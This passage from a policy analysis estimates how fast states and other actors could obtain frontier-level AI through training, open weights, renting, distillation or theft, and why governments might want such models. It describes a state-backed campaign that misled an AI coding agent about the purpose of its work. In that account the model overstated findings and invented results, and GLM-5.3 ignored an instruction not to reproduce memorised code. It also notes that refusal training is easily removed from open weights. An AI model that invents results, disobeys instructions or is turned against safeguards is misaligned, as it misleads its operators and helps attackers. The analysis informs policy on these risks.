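A.X K1 therefore gives some support to Woodward and Rogoyski's conclusion that a determined state can always build last year's model because costs fall so quickly. But V3 was not at the frontier when it appeared, and similar compute does not guarantee similar ability. A training run the size of the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model, would now cost perhaps $350 million to $700 million. Many governments could pay that, but few have 100,000 chips to spare for several months. Most of the states in the table could more realistically aim to match a model from two years ago than one from last year.

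### A coalition at the frontier

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what it would take for a group of middle powers, rich states without the resources of the United States or China, to reach the frontier together. Leicht wrote it after an American export order in June 2026 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. He argues that training a model as good as last year's best is not enough. If the strongest models decide who has military and economic power, a country that follows at a distance will still be at the mercy of the leader. If they do not, the country would do better to import models than to train its own.

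He names the European Union, Canada and Australia as likely founding members. Europe would bring its industry, its public finances and control over the machines that print advanced chips. Canada would contribute researchers, and both Canada and Australia would provide sites for data centres. He would also invite Britain for its researchers and capable civil service, and Japan and South Korea for their wealth and their places in the chip supply chain. He doubts that these last three would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security.

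Leicht estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years. The largest item is about 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to house them, which would cost $275 billion to $300 billion and need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Staff would cost about $65 billion, partly because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. Another $80 billion would be spent on keeping the support of voters and industries, for instance through electricity subsidies. Leicht says he is not an expert on chips or data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

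Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if all went well. He sees several ways for it to fail. The United States could refuse to sell the chips, or offer one member of the coalition a deal good enough to make it leave. Voters could turn against an expensive project that builds a technology they fear. Even a successful model would need customers, and Europe has no AI company with the sales network of the American leaders. If the United States refused to sell chips, Leicht would have the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, which would use up much of its bargaining power. He concludes that none of this will happen in practice.

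Brookings, another American think tank, is also sceptical, arguing that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that the same countries first use their shared control of the supply chain to bargain for access to American models, and build their own only if that fails. But in an interview summarised by Tom Reed, Leicht estimates that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost.

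Leicht largely agrees with Woodward and Rogoyski about what is feasible but disagrees about what is useful. His objection to following the frontier at a distance is less relevant to catastrophic risk, because a model two years behind may be useless for competing with the United States but still help a non-expert make a known pathogen.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The three governments that people most often fear are much harder to assess. Most public information about their AI hardware is several years old, and they all have reason to hide what they buy.

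Russia has the strongest AI industry of the three. Its main developers are Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, an internet company. In November 2025, Sberbank released the weights of a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, which it says it trained from scratch. Russia is also one of the world's largest electricity producers, so power is not the main obstacle.

Russia's ability to train such a model is limited by a shortage of advanced chips. The United States and its allies restricted exports of these chips after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russian chip factories use technology about two decades old. The largest Russian AI machine with well-documented hardware is Yandex's Chervonenkis, which entered the world supercomputer rankings in 2021 with 1,592 Nvidia A100s. At 40% of its maximum speed, it would need more than three years for a training run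 the size of GPT-4's. The size of the GigaChat model suggests that Russia has more computing power than this, but how much more is unknown. Russia has also lost skilled workers, with its digital ministry estimating that about 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022.

Iran has capable universities but little documented hardware. Its Simorgh supercomputer, unveiled in 2021, had a published speed of about half a petaflop, roughly what ten H100s achieve on the same kind of arithmetic. Iranian developers have built Persian-language models, including Dorna, by adapting open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The country has had repeated power cuts, and there was a war there in 2026. There is no public evidence that Iran has trained a model near GPT-4's level from scratch.

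North Korean universities publish research on machine learning, but the country has no publicly known large language model. Lack of money does not fully explain this. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which would pay for 30,000 H100s at the $50,000 per installed chip used earlier. They would draw about 40 to 55 megawatts, less than 2% of the country's estimated average electricity output. Finding a seller would be much harder than paying for the chips or powering them, because United Nations sanctions ban the export of electrical equipment to North Korea. It would also be much harder to find people with experience of large training runs.

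Outsiders do not know how many restricted chips have reached any of the three countries since 2022, what computing hardware their armed forces own, or whether China or anyone else has given them computing power. Any of these resources could shorten their delay considerably. Help from a state that already trains near-frontier models would matter most, because that state could supply both chips and experience.

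### Whether a secret project could be ahead

The public record could also be misleading about stronger states. A secret programme at the frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips, as well as staff who had already trained large models. Both are scarce outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the American government had a secret frontier model, the model would most likely have been trained inside such a company or with chips taken from one.

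China could more easily hide a sizeable programme within the uncertainty about its chip supply. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s, or roughly 16 times the capacity of Horinger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that, without better information on who buys and uses the chips, the American government cannot know what China does with its computing power. A secret programme would still compete for chips with Chinese companies that do not have enough of them, and would probably leave those companies further behind.

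A secret programme would leave other signs. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images and cooling equipment, which are hard to disguise at a large site. Analysts could also look for memory chips that enter a country without appearing in any product, data centres with no customers, and well-known researchers who stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A halt in publishing is a weaker sign in AI, because the leading companies already keep much of their research secret.

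A state might be able to hide a model several months ahead of its public ones, since companies routinely test models before release. A lead of several years is much less likely because it would require either a very large hidden supply of chips or an efficiency breakthrough that nobody else had found.

### Who could match the frontier, and when

The machines described above allow a rough estimate of delay. Suppose that a frontier model of late 2026 took 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, that the compute needed for the same capability falls tenfold a year, and that a state uses one machine for 100 days. Then:

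years until it can match today's frontier = log₁₀(2.5 × 10²⁷ ÷ FLOP in 100 days)

| Machine | FLOP in 100 days | Delay in years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Horinger, China | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |
| Abu Dhabi cloud | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| SK Telecom's cluster, South Korea | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 |
| Chervonenkis, Russia | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 |

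If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, these delays would roughly double. The estimates also assume that each state can learn the newest methods, has people who can apply them, and has enough computing power left over for experiments. Buying new chips would shorten the delays. The table suggests that, without new chips, Japan or the United Arab Emirates might train a model as capable as today's Critical-rated ones around the end of 2028.

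American companies can train a frontier model now, and the American government has power over them. China can train a model as good as the best American models of six to nine months ago, though it is further behind in hacking. It might be able to train a single model at the frontier if its government pooled enough of its companies' chips.

The European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and South Korea could probably follow on their own, about one and a half to three years behind. India and Saudi Arabia would probably take at least as long, though Saudi Arabia could move faster if its planned data centres open on time. A coalition like Leicht's might reach the frontier itself, but its members would first have to agree to pay for it.

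Based on its documented hardware, Russia is probably three or more years behind, though the gap may be smaller if it has many chips that outsiders have not counted. Iran and North Korea are probably further behind, but too little is known about either to estimate how far.

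## Whether a dangerous actor needs to train a model at all

North Korea has no known large language model of its own, but its government could download one that a Chinese company has published. A group or government could avoid most or all of the training by downloading open weights, renting access to a closed model, distilling a stronger model into one of its own, or stealing a closed model's weights. People who think only a few developers can train a frontier model and people who expect falling costs to let many others follow both treat training as the obstacle.

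The table compares these routes with a training run the size of Grok 4's, which would cost about $700 million at the prices used earlier.

| Route | Who could use it | Rough cost | What it yields | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | Almost anyone, though the largest models need many chips | Thousands of dollars to adapt, thousands a day to run | A model some months behind the frontier | The developer's choice not to publish |
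| Renting | Anyone the provider accepts | Tens to hundreds of dollars for a long task | A frontier model, within the provider's limits | Refusals, monitoring and closed accounts |
| Distillation | Organisations that already train models | About $5 million for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, plus the outputs | A model that approaches the stronger one | Limits on bulk use |
| Theft | Mainly states with strong intelligence services | From under $1 million to $1 billion | The full model, without controls | The developer's security |

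### Downloading and adapting open weights

Adapting an open-weight model is cheap. In 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China investigated American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a leading open-weight model takes a few thousand dollars of computing, about a hundred-thousandth of the cost of Grok 4's training run.

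Running the largest models costs more. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one common program for running the model calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, while Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more chips in its own set-up. Renting 64 chips at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $3,100 a day, and buying them at $50,000 each would cost $3.2 million. A rich criminal group could afford either, but a person with a single server would have to use a weaker model. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored about 23 points below it.

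Most safeguards on a closed model work only because the developer controls the servers. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those systems. People who have the weights can also often reverse refusal training easily, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's safeguards gave little protection in simulated tests.

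The strongest safeguards therefore come before publication. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Removing virology data might cut the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three, according to a guess in the 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Attackers could put the knowledge back by training the model further, but this would take extra work.

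### How far open weights trail

Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged about four months since January 2026. Mozilla's estimate is close, at 4.4 months, and uses METR's data on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. In 2024, Epoch AI found a gap of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days each model's weights came out after the first public closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude any time a closed model spent inside its developer's laboratory before its public release.

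Other tests show longer gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, used its own set of tests in an evaluation published in May and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). UK AISI found that the same model did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model released five months earlier, but was more than seven months behind in simulated network attacks.

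UK AISI's overall estimate is that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the estimate was six to ten months. The newer estimate rests mainly on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks, and it thinks its set-up slightly understates what open models can do. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

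UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, these two closed models had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured. Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that summer and autumn partly answered this question about open models.

### Kimi K3 and its successor at the top

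UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model, and updated the assessment on 12 August. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

The assessment included ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's test on 41 browser flaws, described in the previous section. It measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack on each flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's score came entirely from the earlier stages of the attacks. It completed none of the 41, while the best closed models completed an average of 20.

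The other part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence of the gap because it uses information from all ten attempts.

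UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and the model's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than other models' scores. The American closed models ran without their safeguards. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, carried no penalty for setting off alarms, and contained a path designed for an attacker to find. The testers also gave the model its first foothold. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it access and told it to.

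Another open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, soon overtook it. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On a test of detecting flaws, the company's own results put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead, at 84.5% to 83.8%.

Outside tests of GLM-5.3 gave mixed results. Anthropic found that it built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular, an AI security company, found a much larger gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly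 copied code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. Some of its correct answers may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would handle a previously unknown flaw.

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models at hacking. Barry found a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Both estimates fall within the range that UK AISI had given for the previous model, so the jumps of April 2026 did not clearly widen the gap.

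### Renting access

An attacker who wants a current frontier model can try to rent one. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it named GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. They misled the model about the purpose of the work and had it do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical tasks, stepping in at only a few decision points.

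A few of the campaign's intrusion attempts succeeded. The model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. Independent analysts considered the tools unsophisticated and mostly freely available. They thought the new element was the number of operations the model could carry out and coordinate.

China already had companies that could train large models, and DeepSeek's weights were free to download, but the operators used an American service whose owner could observe them. Their reasons are not public. The case shows that a state-sponsored group may rent a foreign model even when its own country can train one.

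Renting a model is also far cheaper than training one. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, a full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The $700 million for Grok 4's training run would pay for more than eight million such attempts. The open models cost less per attempt at their developers' advertised prices, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A provider can refuse requests, close accounts, and verify its customers. It can also withhold its most dangerous models from ordinary customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. These safeguards did not prevent the GTG-1002 campaign, but Anthropic discovered it through monitoring. When an attacker runs a model from downloaded weights, no provider is monitoring its use.

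In late September and early October 2026, an attacker who may have used an open model breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches were far from catastrophic, but they suggest that attackers do not always need the best model.

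### Distillation

Distillation saves a developer much of the work of producing data and working out methods, but it still requires some training, and therefore chips and staff. A company such as Z.ai or a government with its own AI programme could benefit much more than a terrorist group that lacks the chips and staff.

The White House and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In its November 2026 report, the House committee goes further, claiming that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way. It relies on federal investigations that it says found "major PRC developers" had used fraudulent accounts and disguised connections to collect outputs. The foreword makes this accusation without naming the developers, so readers cannot compare it with any particular company's reply.

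In June, researchers at Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity investigations, suggested that the model might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Even without distillation, a model can pick up another model's habits from the many AI-written texts on the internet.

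People also disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission do not match the originals' full performance, but seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the memorandum's claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If distillation closes about half of the gap with American models, as the Institute for Progress says, it speeds up Chinese developers considerably but does not replace their own work.

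American developers can limit distillation by checking who their customers are, looking for bulk collection of outputs and closing suspicious accounts, but they cannot take back outputs already collected. Distillation can also make downloadable models more dangerous. If a company distils a closed model and publishes the resulting model, a criminal group can download it and get some of the closed model's abilities without opening an account with the closed model's developer.

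### Stealing the weights

An attacker who stole a frontier model would have the full model without delay, and no provider could refuse their requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 kinds of attack and divides attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority. The third level, which includes criminal syndicates, covers operations with about ten experienced people and budgets of up to $1 million. The fifth covers about a thousand people and up to $1 billion.

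RAND concluded that developers could not yet protect weights from attackers at the fifth level, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. It considered protection against criminal groups much more achievable. The study is from 2024, when AI models were worse at hacking than they are now, and both attackers and defenders can use the newer models.

At the top of RAND's range, stealing a model could cost more than the $700 million training run. But a state such as Russia or North Korea may find it easier to mount an intelligence operation than to obtain 100,000 advanced chips. The thief would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than to train it.

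An attacker may not have to break into the developer's systems, because the weights can also leak from anyone else who has a copy. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and the weights appeared on the internet about a week later.

### What the cost of training still protects

The cost of training limits who can create a dangerous model, but once one exists, others may be able to use it for a tiny fraction of that cost. So although a terrorist group is very unlikely to train a model near the frontier, it might still obtain one that someone else trained.

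North Korea could take a similar shortcut. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* thinks the country probably could not build a frontier model from scratch, but might be able to adapt an open one on a large scale to give it dangerous abilities. If so, the previous section's estimates of delay would understate the danger, because they assume each state trains its own model.

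The decisions of the few developers who can train such models therefore matter more. They choose whether to publish the weights, whom to serve and how much to spend on security. One developer can also undo another's caution. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it feared misuse, but by September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considered similarly strong at building complete attacks. Governments can influence these decisions too, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

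This argument weakens the claim that non-state groups lack the means, but it also weakens the objection that somebody else will build the dangerous model anyway. A group that can't train such a model itself can only download, rent or steal one that a capable developer has trained. If no capable developer trained one, the group would have to wait until costs fell far enough for it to train its own.

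Most of the evidence for this argument is about hacking, and UK AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities. The essay on open-weight releases estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause an average of around 100,000 additional deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. It puts the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and COVID-19's death toll at 30 million. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 a year, so the estimate depends on a higher chance, deadlier pandemics or other attacks.

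The essay nevertheless concludes that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Independent researchers could study the weights to learn how to control later, more powerful systems, and the public would become more aware of the risks. The conclusion depends on the author's estimate that AI systems have roughly a 30% chance of eventually taking over. Another commenter doubted the benefit, because safety researchers had made little use of DeepSeek's largest models. The author would probably oppose open releases once models could substantially speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

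### Whether defenders can use the interval

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders the kind of critical period that Heim and Pilz describe and UK AISI calls a preparation time. For example, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

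However, Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A lag of four to seven months is useful to a software company that can issue a repair in days, but much less useful to a hospital that replaces its systems once a decade.

Open models can also help with these repairs. Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and volunteer programmers, not just to customers selected by closed developers. It has published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

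The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* expects open models to remain about six months behind the leading closed ones. If the closed models reliably act as people intend but the open ones are dangerous, it argues, the closed models will have those six months to warn people and prepare a response. The essay also expects governments to act after the first serious harm. It reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that even a small attack would lead governments to ban the models responsible. It admits that bioterrorism may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes before a large one.

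A ban after the first attack would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded. It could stop developers from publishing better models and might remove copies from the main websites, but anyone with a copy could keep using it. That copy would not become less useful over time for work with a known pathogen, so governments would need to use the interval for measures such as stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders.

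## The view that governments would want such a model

A model that can break into defended networks would be useful to any army or intelligence service. Its owner could use it to read a rival's plans, disable air defences before an attack, or gain hidden access to a power grid. A model that speeds up weapons research could shorten the development of missiles and drones. People who expect governments to want such models think the danger to others is part of what makes the models valuable, as with a warship or a nuclear weapon. If they are right, an announcement that a model has reached a catastrophic capability may attract some governments instead of frightening them.

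The value of a short lead in AI depends on how a country uses it. In an interview with Reed, Leicht accepts that a research lead of a few months may matter little while a new product still takes 24 months to leave the production line. If AI also automates manufacturing, the leading country can test each product earlier, feed the results back into its models and start sooner on the next product, so its lead grows. In hacking, a lead of a few months may already matter, because attackers can use an unknown flaw only until somebody else finds and repairs it.

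Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks such arguments overstate how readily a better model brings military power. To fight with drones, a country with the best model still needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, and its rival may have a countermeasure. He accepts that a particular gap could be decisive, for example if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure with an AI system that American defences could neither detect nor stop. The argument from advantage is therefore strongest for hacking, where an attacker needs little beyond the model, computers and targets. The operators of the GTG-1002 campaign have already used a rented model for espionage.

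### What armed forces already want

The American armed forces want new models quickly. In early January 2026, the Pentagon ordered the latest AI models deployed within 30 days of their public release, according to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*. Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The conflict between the United States and Iran began in February. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* calls it the first in which the American military has used frontier AI on such a scale. The conflict also brought the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

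The Chinese army is interested too. Reuters examined hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement documents in 2025 and found projects on drone swarms that recognise targets, robotic dogs and real-time analysis of combat. DeepSeek appears in several of the army's procurement documents and Alibaba's Qwen in one, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. The figure doesn't show whether the analysis was any good.

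Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviewed more than 60 papers by Chinese scientists with military links. In Business Today's *Chinese defence AI reportedly trained using OpenAI, Anthropic outputs*, he describes attempts to transfer the reasoning of Western models into smaller ones that the researchers "can control and deploy locally". The possible uses include drone operations and cyber warfare. An army has reason to want its own copy because a foreign company can refuse requests or monitor how its model is used.

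American politicians make stronger claims. In a letter urging strict enforcement of export rules, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, says DeepSeek is already integrated into the Chinese army's systems. The November report by his committee and the House Homeland Security Committee has an annex on Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the army's Cyberspace Force. It also notes that Zhipu is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

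A link between Zhipu and the army would not show that the army regards the company's published models as decisive weapons. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, including foreign armed forces and the people who defend American networks. If Chinese commanders had thought the model gave them a large advantage, they would have had good reason to stop its publication. They may, however, have a stronger version that outsiders have not seen.

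Most documented demand is for planning, recognising targets and sorting information, which fall well short of catastrophic capability. The American directive is more relevant because it applies to the newest models, whatever they can do. If it is still in force, it now covers models that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity.

### The fear of dependence

A government that doesn't want to attack anyone may still want its own frontier model so that no other government can cut off its access. Leicht's warning about being at the mercy of the leader rests on the premises that the best systems could make their owners as powerful as any nation and that the United States is an unreliable supplier. If both are true, a state should build its own frontier system however much it costs. He thinks critics of this argument, himself included, dispute only its premises.

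His evidence for the second premise is the American order of June 2026. The administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the quickest tool available. In his account, it had not seriously considered the effect on its allies. A supplier can therefore cut off a country it has no quarrel with.

European politicians had worried about this for some time. In early 2025, according to the British think tank Chatham House, French president Emmanuel Macron called AI a question of sovereignty and said there is no such thing as "happy vassalage". Barczentewicz writes in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that after the June order, some Europeans saw the "kill switch" they had long feared.

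The usual precedent is satellite navigation, where Russia, China and the European Union have all spent heavily on their own systems although anyone can use the American Global Positioning System (GPS) free. The American armed forces run GPS, and until May 2000 they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. They can also deny the signal in a particular region. Russia maintains GLONASS, which the Soviet Union began launching in 1982. China completed BeiDou in 2020, and a retired Chinese officer has traced the programme to a crisis near Taiwan in 1996, when the army lost track of missiles that he believed had depended on GPS. The European Union has spent more than €10 billion on Galileo, although its members are mostly American allies and the Pentagon objected to the project in 2001.

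The precedent supports the claim that governments will duplicate a capability to escape someone else's control, but it is much less useful for predicting whether they will do so with dangerous AI. A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a second or third system doesn't make anyone at home less safe. Europe also took 17 years to get from its first formal plans in 1999 to Galileo's initial services in 2016. A frontier model that took that long to build would be long out of date by the time it was finished. The $500 billion project that Leicht describes would cost roughly fifty times as much as Galileo.

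Dependence on China raises a similar worry. Rakuten AI 3.0, which had government funding and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that this gives Beijing leverage over both countries. That leverage is weaker than America's because China can only withhold its next model, not withdraw weights that others have already downloaded.

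Governments also have alternatives to owning a frontier model. Leicht himself, in *Import Imperatives*, advises them to combine their own weaker models with several separate contracts for access to the best ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise warns middle powers against trying to be self-sufficient. In the interview with Reed, Leicht calls all such strategies bets that access will continue or that the frontier will matter less than people fear. A government that wants certainty needs its own model, but most governments live with a great deal of uncertainty about the energy, medicines and weapons they buy abroad.

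### The fear of a rival

The rivalry between the United States and China gives each side a reason to keep building even if it would prefer to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the American version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). He proposes slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. But in a passage Qian quotes, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, those projects will pull ahead.

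He fears that outcome for two reasons. The Chinese projects might lose control of their models, which he thinks American companies are working to prevent. Even if the Chinese projects kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He cites the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as agreeing that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejects slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins".

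The limit can be written as a sum. If both countries' speeds are shares of the normal American pace, then:

months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

With a seven-month lead, the United States could run at half speed for 14 months before China caught up, if China kept going at full speed. That would delay American progress by seven months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger, so on these figures the lead is too short for that. This explains why he combines slowing down with tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft, which he expects to widen the lead over the next three to five years.

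But China may slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. If their speed fell to 80% of the normal American pace, the 14 months in the example would become 23. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, which a slowdown in model development would not remove. Both analyses suggest that the United States could be considerably more cautious than people who argue from rivalry often assume.

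Qian objects that the argument has no stopping point. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, she found, they treated a larger lead as always better. A government that reasons this way will keep building whatever the gap, because it can always imagine a secret Chinese advantage that the tests have missed.

Amodei still holds this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His company, Anthropic, would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though he also proposes speed limits that would bind Anthropic.

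Chinese officials speak of leading in AI, but they seldom describe a race to one decisive model. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI could have a "lead goose effect", with other countries following China, and the Chinese internet regulator has compared AI's promise to what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. Both statements appear in *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that Chinese leaders want AI for economic growth and military strength, and that their discussions are less abstract than American talk of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

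The closest Chinese counterpart to Amodei's fear is a fear of American control. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. This hostile commentary doesn't state what the government plans to build, but it does suggest that Beijing would see an American monopoly as a threat. That would give Beijing a reason to seek a frontier model even if its present aims are mostly commercial.

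### Regimes that fear attack

A weak or isolated government might want a catastrophic model for deterrence. It cannot win a war against a stronger enemy, but it might prevent one by threatening terrible damage in response to an attack. North Korea reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and accepted severe poverty and sanctions to continue its programme. Its state media have pointed to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up their nuclear programmes and were later overthrown and killed. The war in Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, has probably strengthened North Korea's belief in deterrence.

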